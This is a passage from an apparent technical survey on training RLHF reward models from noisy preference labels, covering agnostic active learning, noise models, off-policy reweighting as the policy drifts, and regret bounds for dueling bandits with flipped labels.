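Suppose each pair contrasts a longer answer with a shorter one, and people prefer the longer answer only if it adds enough detail. If the pairs are placed on a scale from 0 to 1 by how much detail the longer answer adds, the learner has to find the cut-off above which people prefer it. With random pairs, the number of labels needed grows like 1/Δ, where Δ is the target error rate. Binary search, which always queries the middle of the remaining range, needs about log₂(1/Δ) labels. For Δ = 0.01, binary search needs 7 labels, while random pairs need a few hundred.

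With a flip rate of 10%, however, there is a 52% chance that at least one of the 7 labels is wrong, and the first wrong label permanently excludes the true cut-off.

A learner that avoids this trap can still go wrong by comparing classifiers only on the examples it found informative. Suppose 900 of 1,000 pairs are easy and 100 are hard. One reward model gets 2% of the easy pairs and 50% of the hard ones wrong, for a total of 68 errors. Another gets 10% and 30% wrong, for a total of 120. A learner that collects labels only on hard pairs will choose the second model. *Agnostic Active Learning* (Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford, 2006) calls this the main challenge that noise adds. Without noise, a single wrong prediction rules out a classifier, wherever the example came from. But even the best classifier gets some noisy labels wrong, so the learner has to compare error rates, which depend on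 the examples used to measure them.

### Querying where plausible classifiers disagree

Balcan and colleagues' algorithm, A² (for "agnostic active"), works as follows:

1. Start with every classifier under consideration.
2. Find the region of disagreement, which contains every pair on which at least two remaining classifiers give different answers.
3. Draw random pairs from this region and have annotators label them.
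4. Compute an upper and a lower confidence limit for each classifier's error rate in the region. Drop every classifier whose lower limit is above the smallest upper limit.
5. Once the region has shrunk to half its previous probability, discard the labels and return to step 2.

This avoids the bias because all remaining classifiers give the same answers outside the region, so they make the same errors there. Any difference between their overall error rates comes from inside the region, where it is also easier to detect. If the region contains a tenth of all pairs, a difference of 1 percentage point overall is a difference of 10 points within it.

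A single wrong label shifts the confidence limits slightly but doesn't remove a classifier. Earlier labels determine the region the learner samples from, but that region stays fixed while the learner collects each sample. The pairs in each new sample are therefore independent draws from one distribution, so ordinary statistics apply. The algorithm needs no assumption about what causes the noise, only that examples come independently from a fixed distribution.

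However, the guarantee measures error against the recorded labels. If annotators consistently approve of confident wrong answers, the best classifier by this standard is one that predicts their approval, and A² will find it efficiently.

### Querying at random and weighting the labels

A learner can give each pair some chance of being labelled instead of ruling out whole regions. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) introduced a method of this kind, in which pairs arrive one at a time. The learner sets a query probability p for each pair, which may depend on the pair and on everything seen so far. With probability p, an annotator labels the pair, and the label is given weight 1/p in training.

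A pair with loss ℓ therefore contributes ℓ/p with probability p and nothing otherwise, which averages to ℓ. This holds for any positive p, as long as the coin toss doesn't depend on the label the annotator would give. The proof is the same martingale argument that handled flipped labels under adaptive queries. If p never falls below p_min, then with probability at least 1 − δ the weighted average loss of each of N classifiers after T pairs is within

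(√2/p_min)·√((ln N + ln(2/δ))/T)

of its true average. In their main algorithm, Beygelzimer and colleagues set p to the largest difference in loss, on that pair, between any two classifiers still in the running.

When p = 0.1, each wrong label counts as ten. Suppose 1,000 pairs arrive, the learner queries each with probability 0.1, and annotators flip 10% of labels. On average the learner gets 100 labels, 10 of them wrong, and these count as 100 wrong labels in 1,000. This matches the annotators' error rate, so the weighting introduces no bias. But the weighted number of wrong labels has a standard deviation of 31, compared with 9 if annotators had labelled every pair. Most of that increase comes from having only a tenth of the labels, and 100 randomly chosen labels would give much the same uncertainty. Unequal weights do more harm. A wrong label on a pair that the learner considered nearly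 settled, and so queried with probability 0.1, can outweigh nine correct labels on pairs that it queried with probability 1.

The weights can be combined with the correction for flips. If the flip rate ε is known and doesn't depend on the coin toss, dividing the corrected loss by p keeps it unbiased. The weight 1/p multiplies the correction's factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), so with p = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, a flip changes the total loss by 12.5 times as much as it would in ordinary training.

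Weighted data is also useful to developers who fit new reward models to old labels. If the learner records the probability p of querying each label, the weighted data gives unbiased error estimates even for models that weren't used to choose the queries. Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2010) point out in *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* that methods like A² leave behind a biased dataset, which a different kind of model can't freely reuse. A single computational approximation can also make such methods discard the best classifier permanently.

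### How many labels noise costs

How many labels active learning saves depends on how quickly the region of disagreement shrinks as bad classifiers are ruled out. The disagreement coefficient, θ, measures this using the classifiers that differ from the best one on at most a fraction r of pairs. The probability that at least two of these classifiers disagree on a random pair is divided by r, and θ is the largest value of this ratio over all r.

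For a cut-off on a uniform scale, the nearby classifiers have cut-offs up to r away on either side. The region where they disagree has probability 2r, so θ = 2. If people instead prefer the longer answer only when it adds a moderate amount of detail, the learner must find an interval. *Rates of Convergence in Active Learning* (Hanneke, 2011) gives θ for an interval as the larger of 4 and 1/width, which is 100 if the interval contains 1% of pairs. A linear reward model produces linear classifiers through the origin, for which θ is between about 0.8√d and 3.1√d if the feature differences point in all directions equally often.

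Let ν be the best classifier's error rate and d the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the classifiers are. For linear reward models, d is the number of features. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the number of labels needed to get within Δ of the best error rate is:

| Method | No noise (ν = 0) | Noise rate ν, no other assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | d/Δ | dν/Δ² |
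| A² | θd·log(1/Δ), for its noise-free version | θ²d·ν²/Δ², plus a term in log(1/Δ) |
| Lower bound for any active learner | depends on the classifiers | dν²/Δ² |

The ν²/Δ² term can't be avoided. Beygelzimer and colleagues (2008) prove the lower bound with a distribution that puts most of its weight on one obvious example. The rest is spread over d − 1 examples whose labels favour one answer with probability 1/2 + γ, where γ = Δ/(ν + 2Δ). An active learner can skip the obvious example, but it still needs about 1/γ² labels for each of the others. For ν = 0.2 and Δ = 0.01, those labels split about 55–45 and 1/γ² is 484.

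Active learning can therefore reduce the number of labels needed here by a factor of at most about 1/ν compared with random selection. This factor is 5 when ν = 0.2, and it doesn't grow as the target gets stricter. A² may not achieve even this reduction when θ is large. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) removes θ from the leading term and shows that a reduction factor proportional to 1/ν is achievable for every class of classifiers.

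For preference labels, ν is rarely small, because both close preferences and annotator mistakes contribute to it. In the earlier example of clear and close summaries, 80% of labels matched the majority's preference when annotators made no mistakes. Even a perfect reward model would disagree with the other 20%, so ν would be 0.2, and a 10% flip rate would raise it to 0.26.

The 2008 experiments, which revealed existing labels on request, roughly match this pattern. On a spam dataset, importance weighting used 44% of the labels and had an error rate of 9.0%, compared with 8.9% for ordinary training. On a yeast dataset, it used 82% of the labels and had an error rate of 28.8%, compared with 28.6% for ordinary training.

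The theory is less helpful for the logistic loss that reward models use, because Beygelzimer and colleagues' bound on the share of pairs queried then includes a factor of up to 1 + e^B, where B is the largest reward difference. With B = 2 and a disagreement coefficient θ of 2, the bound is below 100% only if the best achievable loss is under 1.5% of its maximum. The best achievable loss on preference labels with 80% agreement is far higher than that.

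### Noise with a known structure

Active learning can save more labels when there is a limit on how close the labels for a pair can be to an even split. Under bounded noise, also called Massart noise, at least a share 1 − β of the labels on every pair favours the same output, with β below one half. A learner can then determine which output is favoured in any single pair from a limited number of repeated labels, or from labels on similar pairs. Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, prove that for simple classes such as cut-offs, the number of labels grows like 1/(1 − 2β)² times a power of log(1/Δ), which preserves most of the saving possible without noise. For linear classifiers with two or more features, however, some distributions of examples rule out such savings even without noise. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) likewise describes exponential savings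 as typical only of fairly simple classes under favourable noise.

Bradley-Terry preferences fit this assumption badly. Labels for a pair with a reward difference of 0.1 split 52.5–47.5 even if nobody makes a mistake, so β is at least 0.475 and the factor 1/(1 − 2β)² is at least 400. The factor grows without bound as the reward difference approaches zero.

Tsybakov noise is a better fit. It allows near-ties but limits how common they are. The share of pairs whose labelling probability is within γ of one half is at most a constant times γ^(α/(1−α)), for some α between 0 and 1. If reward differences are spread smoothly around zero, this share is proportional to γ, which corresponds to α = ½. Hanneke and Yang show that active learning then needs on the order of 1/Δ labels, compared with 1/Δ^1.5 for random selection. Ignoring constants and logarithms, active learning needs 10 times fewer labels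 at Δ = 0.01 and 100 times fewer at Δ = 0.0001. Their result assumes that some classifier under consideration gives the more probable answer on every pair.

Random flips at a constant rate ε leave α unchanged. They multiply every labelling probability's distance from one half by 1 − 2ε, which makes near-ties more common, and shrink every difference in error rates by the same factor. Substituting both changes into Hanneke and Yang's bound multiplies it by 1/(1 − 2ε)² for any α, the same factor as for loss correction.

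Errors concentrated on close pairs are worse because they can change α itself. Suppose annotators are so unreliable on close pairs that when the true margin over 50–50 halves, the recorded margin falls to a quarter of its previous value. Then α falls from ½ to ⅓, and the saving at Δ = 0.01 drops from a factor of 10 to less than 5.

### When the policy changes the pool

All these theorems assume that the learner picks queries from a fixed distribution of examples, called the pool. In RLHF, the policy generates the pool, so the pool changes as training updates the policy.

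Importance weights correct for how the learner chose from the pairs it saw, but not for which pairs the policy wrote. The martingale proof still works when the pool changes, but the weighted loss then estimates the average loss over all rounds so far. Suppose one reward model has an error rate of 5% in rounds 1 to 4 and 30% in round 5, while another has 12% in every round. If the rounds are equally large, the averages are 10% and 12%, so the learner chooses the first model, even though it is much worse on what the policy currently writes. Correcting for this requires a second weight, based on how likely the old and new policies are to write each output.

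This problem can be more permanent in A², which may drop a reward model that does poorly on early outputs but would have been the best on later ones. If one reward model is best in every round, A² will keep it unless the confidence limits fail, which is unlikely. Having the same best model throughout also means that an average excess error below Δ/5 over five equal rounds guarantees an excess error below Δ in each. This stricter target requires few extra labels without noise, because the number of labels depends on log(1/Δ), but with noise the ν²/Δ² term becomes 25 times as large.

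*Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (2025) studies the related problem of finding one classifier that does well on each of k distributions. One of its algorithms keeps the logarithmic dependence on Δ, but only if Δ is at least (k + d)ν. With k = 5, d = 10 and a noise rate ν of 1%, the target Δ must be at least 15%. In this problem the learner can also sample from all k distributions, but a learner whose policy is changing can't sample from future versions of that policy.

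The number of labels needed to overcome noise also changes between rounds. If all the reward differences between a policy's outputs halve as it stabilizes, near-ties become about twice as common, which doubles Hanneke and Yang's bound when α = ½. The disagreement coefficient, θ, also depends on the pool. Hanneke's 2011 paper shows that θ can change by at most a factor of four if no set of examples becomes more than twice or less than half as probable. This limit doesn't apply when the new policy generates outputs that the old one never did.

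Generating the pool could reduce the number of labels needed. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (2026) shows that, without noise, learners that make up their own examples need only logarithmically many labels for some classes where learners restricted to a pool need more. A language model could, for example, write two answers that differ only in politeness. But Balcan and colleagues note that people have difficulty labelling artificial examples, so using such examples might raise the error rate.

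### Are the most informative pairs also the hardest to label?

Balcan and colleagues describe most active learning strategies as "noise seeking" because they query examples near the boundary between two answers. These examples are the most useful for locating the boundary, but their labels are often the noisiest. In preference learning, the boundary consists of pairs with equal rewards.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) proposes a greedy method that computes a confidence interval for each pair's reward difference and queries the pair whose interval would have to shrink most to exclude zero. It ignores any pair whose interval already excludes zero, even if that interval is wide. In one theoretical example, each of d pairs tests a separate feature. The reward difference is 1 for all but one of the pairs and a small value s for the last. A method that always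 queries the most uncertain feature needs about d/s² labels, while the greedy method needs about d + 1/s². For d = 100 and s = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, before constants and logarithms.

Zhao and Jun's more elaborate algorithm has a guarantee for any set of pairs, but it must collect a second set of labels on the pairs it chose, because their confidence bound is valid only if the labels used for the final fit didn't influence the choice of pairs. The self-normalised bound from the previous section would make the second set unnecessary, but for a single pair it can be wider by a factor of roughly √d.

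Their theory assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, with no additional flips. Whether close pairs remain the best ones to query depends on where the flips occur. One way to see this is through Fisher information, which measures how precisely a label pins down the reward difference. If s is now the share of recorded labels favouring A, the information per label is the squared rate at which s changes with the reward difference, divided by s(1 − s). With known flip rates, this gives:

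| Flips | Equal rewards | Reward difference of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.018 |
| 10% on every pair | 0.16 | 0.002 |
| 40% on close pairs, none on clear pairs | 0.01 | 0.018 |

Accidental flips at a constant rate make close pairs relatively more valuable, because a surprising label on a clear pair is probably a mistake. If annotators are instead confused mainly by close pairs, clear pairs become the better choice, and a selection rule that assumes no flips would use most of its labels on the least informative pairs.

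Choosing pairs on which several reward models disagree, as Christiano and colleagues did, is somewhat safer than choosing pairs whose predicted preference is near 50–50. After training on many labels for a near-tie, the reward models should all predict a near-tie, and the learner will stop querying that pair. A rule based only on closeness to 50–50 would keep selecting it. Early in training, however, reward models disagree about many pairs that people also find difficult, and their disagreement doesn't show whether another label would help.

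It is not clear how often annotators make more errors on the pairs that models find uncertain. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) reports that uncertain examples typically have noisier labels, and finds that assigning examples to the right annotators reduces the number of wrong labels. But its noise model assumes that errors depend on the classifier's uncertainty, and even in its test based on real crowd workers, a model generated most of the labels. The results therefore show what developers could gain if the assumption is right. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes similar methods for preferences, which estimate each annotator's reliability and choose the pair and the annotator together.

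Another remedy is to leave near-ties undecided. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) lets the classifier abstain when the two labels are almost equally likely, and proves that this avoids noise-seeking and can exponentially reduce the number of labels needed. For a reward model, abstaining would mean treating the pair as a tie, which does little harm if the rewards are almost equal. It does more harm if the labels split evenly because half the annotators failed to notice that a confident answer was wrong.

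Active selection has had mixed results in experiments on preference queries. Zhao and Jun report that their methods needed fewer labels than existing ones on real preference datasets. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares active and random queries on 12 simulated control tasks. Its algorithm did worse overall when it chose pairs by disagreement than when it chose them at random, mainly because of very poor results on two tasks. The main experiments used error-free synthetic labels, and a further test used labels from crowd workers. Crowd workers' preferences differ, which may make them hard for a single reward model to capture. The paper leaves methods for multiple annotators to future work.

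## Can old comparisons be reweighted for the current policy if some labels are wrong?

Developers can reweight old comparisons for the current policy if the old policy sometimes wrote outputs like the current policy's and people's preferences haven't changed. They can calculate the weights even if some labels are wrong, but reweighting doesn't fix those labels, so developers must also correct for flipped labels. Otherwise, reweighting can make the estimated rewards less accurate than leaving the data unweighted. Making both corrections can require many times more labels.

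### When the mix of pairs matters

Weighted training multiplies the loss on each old pair by its importance weight, which is the pair's probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the distribution that produced it. The average weighted loss on old pairs is then an unbiased estimate of the average loss on new ones. Shimodaira, in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), showed that with plenty of data these weights are best if the model is misspecified (no setting of its parameters gives the true probabilities), and equal weights are best if it is not.

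The best fit of a misspecified model depends on where the data lie. For example, a straight line fitted to a curve follows the part of the curve with the most data, so its slope changes when the data move. A correct model has one set of parameters that fits everywhere, and any pairs that are informative about those parameters can be used to estimate them. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved that with a correct model and enough data, no method can improve on ordinary unweighted training by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Their result covers logistic regression, and therefore the Bradley-Terry model with linear rewards.

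It's less clear whether neural reward models are correctly specified. Ge and colleagues argue that large models are flexible enough to be approximately correct, but *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) points out that such models can be misspecified too.

### How flips make a correct model wrong

Suppose that the two outputs in each pair differ by x on a single feature and that the true reward difference is θx, with θ = 2. Annotators flip 20% of labels, and developers fit θ with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. With plenty of labels, they get:

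| Queries | True reward difference | True preference | Recorded share | Fitted reward difference | Fitted θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.5 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 1.14 |
| x = 2 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 1.32 | 0.66 |

The annotators, their preferences and the flip rate are the same in both rows, but changing only the pairs reduced the estimate of θ by almost half. The flips make a correct model misspecified, because no value of θ reproduces both recorded shares. The corrected loss from earlier, which averages to the clean loss, recovers θ = 2 in both cases.

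A more flexible reward model wouldn't solve this. If three outputs have rewards 0, 2 and 4 and 20% of labels are flipped, the labels imply a difference of 0.99 between neighbours, so the first and last should differ by 1.97. But the labels comparing those two directly imply a difference of 1.32. No set of three rewards fits all three comparisons, so the best-fitting rewards depend on how often each comparison appears.

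Suppose that 90% of the old policy's pairs have x = 0.5 and 10% have x = 2, and that the current policy reverses these shares. The importance weights are then 1/9 and 9. The old data give θ = 0.89 without weights and 0.66 with them, which is further from the true value. The weighting works as intended, since the weighted estimate correctly predicts that 79% of recorded labels on the x = 2 pairs will favour the better output. But people prefer that output 98% of the time, and the unweighted estimate predicts 86%, which is closer.

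The error also affects the policy. The best policy under the penalised objective depends on the reward divided by β, so training with θ = 0.66 instead of 2 has the same effect as tripling the KL penalty.

### Reweighting the reward model as the policy changes

In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama apply Shimodaira's argument to RLHF. They assume that the reward model generally cannot represent people's true reward function. More labels on the starting policy's outputs bring the reward model closer to the best approximation for those outputs. Once the policy has changed, a different approximation would be best, and ordinary training on the old labels will not reach it, however many there are. The policy updates then use the wrong rewards, so even unlimited data and training may not produce the best policy.

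Their remedy is to weight each old pair by

w = [π_new(A)/π_old(A)] · [π_new(B)/π_old(B)],

where the probabilities are those of writing each output for the given prompt. If the current policy is three times as likely as the old one to write each output, w is 9. Developers have both policies, so they can calculate this weight without any new labels or outputs. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, use the same weight in DPO to approximate training on fresh pairs, and propose clipping it because its variance can be extremely high.

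Ackermann and colleagues also prove an error bound. Let W be the largest possible weight, C the largest possible loss on one pair and n the number of pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the reweighted model's loss on the current policy's pairs exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at most

4W·R + W·C·√(2·ln(2/δ)/n).

R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class of reward models can fit pure noise on n pairs. It shrinks as n grows if the parameters are bounded. Ordinary training has the same bound without W, but only for the loss on the old policy's pairs.

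In theory, the reward model needs retraining after every policy update. That would cost too much, so the algorithm works in stages:

1. Label pairs from the starting policy and train a reward model on them.
2. Train the policy against this reward model on 100,000 samples. Most of the experiments use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.
3. Compute the weights for the current policy and retrain the reward model on the same labels.
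4. Return to step 2, but measure the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the original one.

The first experiment used a toy problem with a two-dimensional action and a wavy reward function. The reward model had only four hidden units, too few to represent the true reward. Ordinary PPO stopped improving early, while the reweighted version came close to the best policy in three stages.

That experiment used the weights as calculated, which isn't practical for text. If every token in two 50-token summaries becomes 10% more likely, the pair's weight is 1.1^100, or about 14,000. For language models, Ackermann and colleagues therefore raised the weights to the power 0.001. They also replaced the old policy's probability in the denominator with a mixture of 90% old and 10% new, which limits the ratio to 10 before the exponent is applied. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026)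 compares several rules for choosing such an exponent when the model is wrong.

The experiments on text used summaries of TL;DR posts and short chatbot requests from the AlpacaFarm dataset. A larger "gold" reward model took the place of people, both to label the training pairs and to judge the results. The table shows how often it preferred the trained policy's answer to the reference answer in the dataset:

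| Task and model | PPO | DPO | Reweighted, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 43.7% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 64.8% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B (GRPO in place of PPO) | 64.9% | 70.3% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 12.4% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 67.6% | 69.5% |

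The gains on summaries are large, but the weights probably didn't cause most of them. With the flattening described above, no pair can have a weight above 1.0023, and a pair that has become a million times less likely still has a weight of 0.986. In a single-run comparison, ordinary PPO reached 59.6%. Moving the reference point of the KL penalty, with no change to the reward model, raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Since results in the main experiment varied by two or three points between random seeds, the weights may have contributed nothing with two stages.

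Weaker flattening didn't help either. Exponents from 0.001 to 0.03 gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.4%, with no clear trend. The comparison lacks a useful control, which is a reward model retrained with all weights set to 1. The results support the staged procedure as a whole much better than they support importance weighting.

The experiments also don't show how well the method works when some labels are wrong. The gold model always chose the output with the higher reward, so no labels were flipped, even by the randomness of Bradley-Terry preferences. In one further run, the labels came from a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, and the win rate was 57.0% for PPO and 70.4% for the method. GPT-4.1 nano slightly favoured whichever answer came first, so some labels were probably wrong, but Ackermann and colleagues didn't measure how many or add a correction.

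### What happens to the wrong labels

The full importance weight would include the ratio of the recorded label's probability under current conditions to its probability under the old ones. Ackermann and colleagues cancel these two probabilities, which is valid only if annotators treat a given pair alike at both times. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes how this assumption can fail. A systematic shift in the annotators' state enters the reward model, and policy training then magnifies it. If the shift changes a reward difference by Δr, the relative odds of the two outputs under the ideal policy change by a factor of exp(Δr/β). A shift that turns an even split into 55–45 corresponds to Δr = 0.2. With β = 0.05, the value in most of Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, this shift changes the odds by a factor of 55.

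This condition is weaker if developers correct each old label with the flip rate that applied when the annotator gave it. Today's flip rate then doesn't matter, and only people's true preferences need to have stayed the same.

The weights are calculated from the two policies' probabilities, so label errors don't directly affect them. *Transfer Learning with Label Noise* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about covariate shift in general. Noise doesn't interfere with correcting the mix of examples, but training still has to allow for it. Noise does more damage under other kinds of shift, where a method uses the labels to estimate how common each answer has become. It can also do damage if developers guess the correct labels before applying weights. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026), which studies classification without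 individual labels, notes that errors in the guesses carry over into the weighting. Its method, which does both steps at once, performed about as well or better.

Under pair-dependent noise, reweighting changes the overall flip rate. In the earlier example, annotators make mistakes only on close pairs. Close pairs get a weight of 2 and clear pairs get ½, so the weighted share of wrong labels nearly doubles even though no labels were added.

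The old labels also helped to train the current policy, so the weights depend on the labels they multiply. Suppose that ten unusual styles are all clearly worse than the policy's normal style, and that each was compared with it once in the old data. At a flip rate of 10%, one of the ten labels is wrong on average. Training makes the mislabelled style more common and the others rarer. If the policy becomes ten times as likely to write the mislabelled style, half as likely to write each of the others and equally likely to write the normal one, the wrong label gets a weight of 10 and the nine correct labels get a total weight of 4.5. A reward model that treats unusual styles as similar would then score them above the normal style.

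The corrected loss doesn't remove this bias, because its proof requires the weight to be fixed before the annotator gives the label. Ackermann and colleagues' error bound has a similar limitation, since it assumes the weights are independent of the labels. Developers could avoid this problem by training the policy on one part of the labels and reweighting only the rest. Each later stage would then need its own unused labels.

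### The cost of combining both corrections

The range of the corrected loss is up to 1/(1 − 2ε) times as wide as that of the ordinary loss, and weights of up to W widen it by a further factor of W. With W = 9 and ε = 0.2, the total factor is

9/(1 − 0.4) = 15.

This multiplies the second term of the error bound by up to 15, and a similar calculation multiplies the first by up to 12. If the error shrinks like 1/√n, a factor of 15 means that reaching the same bound takes 225 times as many labels. That is the worst case, and the number of extra labels actually needed depends on which pairs have large weights and how noisy their labels are.

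The example with θ = 2 happens to come close to the worst case. For the old data, in which 10% of pairs have x = 2, the approximate standard error of the estimated θ with 10,000 labels is:

| | No flips | 20% flips, corrected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Importance weights | 0.11 | 0.56 |

Flipped labels and weights together raise the standard error by a factor of 13. Once developers have corrected for flips, the model is correct and the weights are unnecessary. Leaving them out reduces the standard error from 0.56 to 0.11. It therefore makes sense to correct for flips first and add weights only if the reward model still fits badly.

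Capping the weights reduces the variance but changes the target. With a cap of 3 in this example, the x = 0.5 pairs would have 25% of the total weight, although they make up 10% of what the current policy generates.

Some guarantees for old, partly wrong labels don't use importance weights. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) bounds how much reward the final policy loses, using assumptions about how well the old pairs cover the outputs that matter. Its bound shrinks like 1/√n, while the bound in Chowdhury and colleagues' analysis of robust DPO shrinks like 1/n^(1/4) under the same kind of noise. But policy drift tends to undermine the coverage assumptions.

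### Matching outputs instead of weighting them

Another way to adapt a reward model without new labels is to make its internal representation of new outputs resemble that of old ones. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) does this with a method called DIAL. It needs labelled pairs from a source, such as the old policy, and unlabelled outputs from a target, such as the current policy. A language model turns each output into a vector, from which one small network computes the reward. A second network, the critic, estimates the Wasserstein distance between the source and target vectors, which is the least average distance the vectors in one set must move to match the other set. Training adjusts the language model both to fit the source labels and to reduce this distance.

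Wu and Choudhury bound the error on the target by the error on the source plus K/2 times the Wasserstein distance between the two, where K limits how quickly the reward can change. Unlike an importance weight, this distance remains finite even when the new outputs don't overlap with the old ones at all.

Using only English labels, DIAL raised average accuracy on Korean, Thai and Chinese from 62.1% to 66.1%. With ten labelled safety comparisons and a large unlabelled set from the same dataset, accuracy rose from 84.5% to 92.0%. One experiment tested policy drift directly, using prompts that a model should either answer or refuse. After each round of PPO, Wu and Choudhury adapted the reward model to the latest policy's responses. Over three random seeds, the policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts. However, they chose this task because it has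 objectively correct answers, which most preference queries lack.

Matching requires no importance weights, so correcting for flipped labels would introduce only the correction's own factor of 1/(1 − 2ε). But matching relies on pairing new outputs with old outputs of similar quality, which unlabelled data can't confirm. In an example from Wu and Choudhury, the task is to find the odd one out. If the source task has one vegetable among fruits and the target task has one fruit among vegetables, the method could match fruits with vegetables and learn to pick whatever is not a fruit, which is right on every source question but wrong on every target question.

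Matching the vectors can also cause errors when the policy improves. The reward depends only on the vector, so if the old and new vectors matched perfectly, the current policy's outputs would have the same distribution of rewards as the old ones, however much better they had become. Suppose half of the old outputs were good and 80% of the new ones are. A perfectly matched reward model that rated the old outputs correctly would rate only half of the new ones as good, so at least 30% of the new outputs would be good but rated bad. In practice, the preference loss competes with the matching, and the match is only partial.

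### Where old data are almost absent

Ackermann and colleagues note that a language model gives every possible output some positive probability, so the weights are always defined. But some possible outputs may never appear in the dataset, which leaves no samples of them to reweight. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) show in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that accurate estimates typically require about e^L samples, where L is the KL divergence of the target distribution from the one that produced the data.

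For preference pairs, L is twice the divergence for one output, because the current policy writes both. The summarisation experiments had 278,496 training pairs, which is about e^12.5, so unflattened weights would work only up to a divergence of about 6 per output. A 50-token summary reaches that divergence if its tokens are on average about 13% more likely under the new policy than under the old. At a divergence of 20 per output, developers would need more than 10^17 pairs.

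When the data are too sparse, the weights may not show it. Suppose half of the current policy's pairs feature a style that appeared in only one in 100,000 of the old policy's pairs. With 10,000 old comparisons, there is a 90% chance that none contains the style. Every weight is then about 0.5, and their variance is almost zero, which is normally a good sign. Only the average weight, which should be close to 1, shows that half of the current policy's distribution is missing from the data, and rescaling the weights to average 1 would remove even this evidence.

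If one old comparison does contain the new style, its weight is about 50,000, or 91% of the total. With a 10% flip rate, there is a one-in-ten chance that almost all of the reweighted evidence comes from a single wrong label. Flattening or capping the weight would reduce the effect of a wrong label, but the reward model would then depend mainly on comparisons that don't involve the style.

At that point developers need new labels. The simplest choice is to label the current policy's own outputs, but *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) recommends sampling more often from outputs that training has made rare, since some may be good outputs that the reward model underrated.

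## How much regret do wrong labels cause in online learning?

Random label flips at a known rate ε cause fairly little extra regret. They multiply the usual bound by 1/(1 − 2ε), and the average regret per round still shrinks towards zero. Errors that depend on the pair being compared can cause much more. An adversary who may flip C labels can make any learner lose reward in proportion to C, and a learner without protection against such flips may lose far more. The theorems behind these results cover learners that choose all their own data, but they assume much simpler rewards than a language model's.

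### A learner that chooses every pair

A contextual dueling bandit is a learning problem that runs for T rounds. In each round, the learner receives a context x, such as a prompt, picks two outputs a and b, and sees one label saying which is better. There is no dataset at the start and no fixed distribution of pairs. The regret of a round is the reward that the two outputs lose compared with the best output for that prompt:

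2r(x, best) − r(x, a) − r(x, b).

A round has zero regret only if both outputs are as good as the best one, and comparing the best output with itself provides no information. The learner therefore has to give up some reward to learn.

Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that the chance of preferring a to b is a known increasing function of the reward difference, called the link. Under Bradley-Terry, the link is the logistic function σ. Their bounds depend on κ, the smallest slope of the link over all reward differences that can occur. Where the link is flat, a label reveals little about the size of the reward difference. For the logistic link, 1/κ is about 10 if reward differences can reach 2, and about 57 if they can reach 4.

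As before, let u be the difference between the two outputs' feature vectors, and let V add up the matrices u·uᵀ over past queries. The uncertainty of a pair is s = √(uᵀV⁻¹u), which is large if few earlier pairs differed in the direction of u. The learner picks the pair with the highest value of

r̂(x, a) + r̂(x, b) + ρ·s,

where r̂ is the estimated reward and ρ is the confidence radius, a limit on how far the estimated weights are likely to be from the true ones. The last term is a bonus for uncertainty, and this approach is known as optimism.

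Di and colleagues show that the rule loses at most 2ρs per round, because if some other output could still be much better than the two chosen, pairing it with one of them would have scored higher. Every label reduces the uncertainty in its direction, so the sum of s² over all rounds is at most about d, up to logarithms, and the sum of s is at most about √(dT). With clean labels ρ is about √d, so total regret is of order d√T, or d√T/κ once the slope is included. Leaving out κ and constants, d = 10 and T = 10,000 give a regret of 1,000, or 0.1 per round. After a million rounds, the average falls to 0.01 per round.

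This guarantee needs no coverage assumption, because the bonus makes the learner collect the coverage it needs.

### Random flips at a known rate

If annotators flip each label with probability ε, the chance that the recorded label favours a is

ε + (1 − 2ε)·σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)).

This is itself a valid link. It increases with the reward difference as long as ε is below one half, and the probabilities for the two outputs still add up to 1. Its slope is 1 − 2ε times the slope of σ, so κ becomes (1 − 2ε)κ and the regret bound becomes

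d√T/((1 − 2ε)κ).

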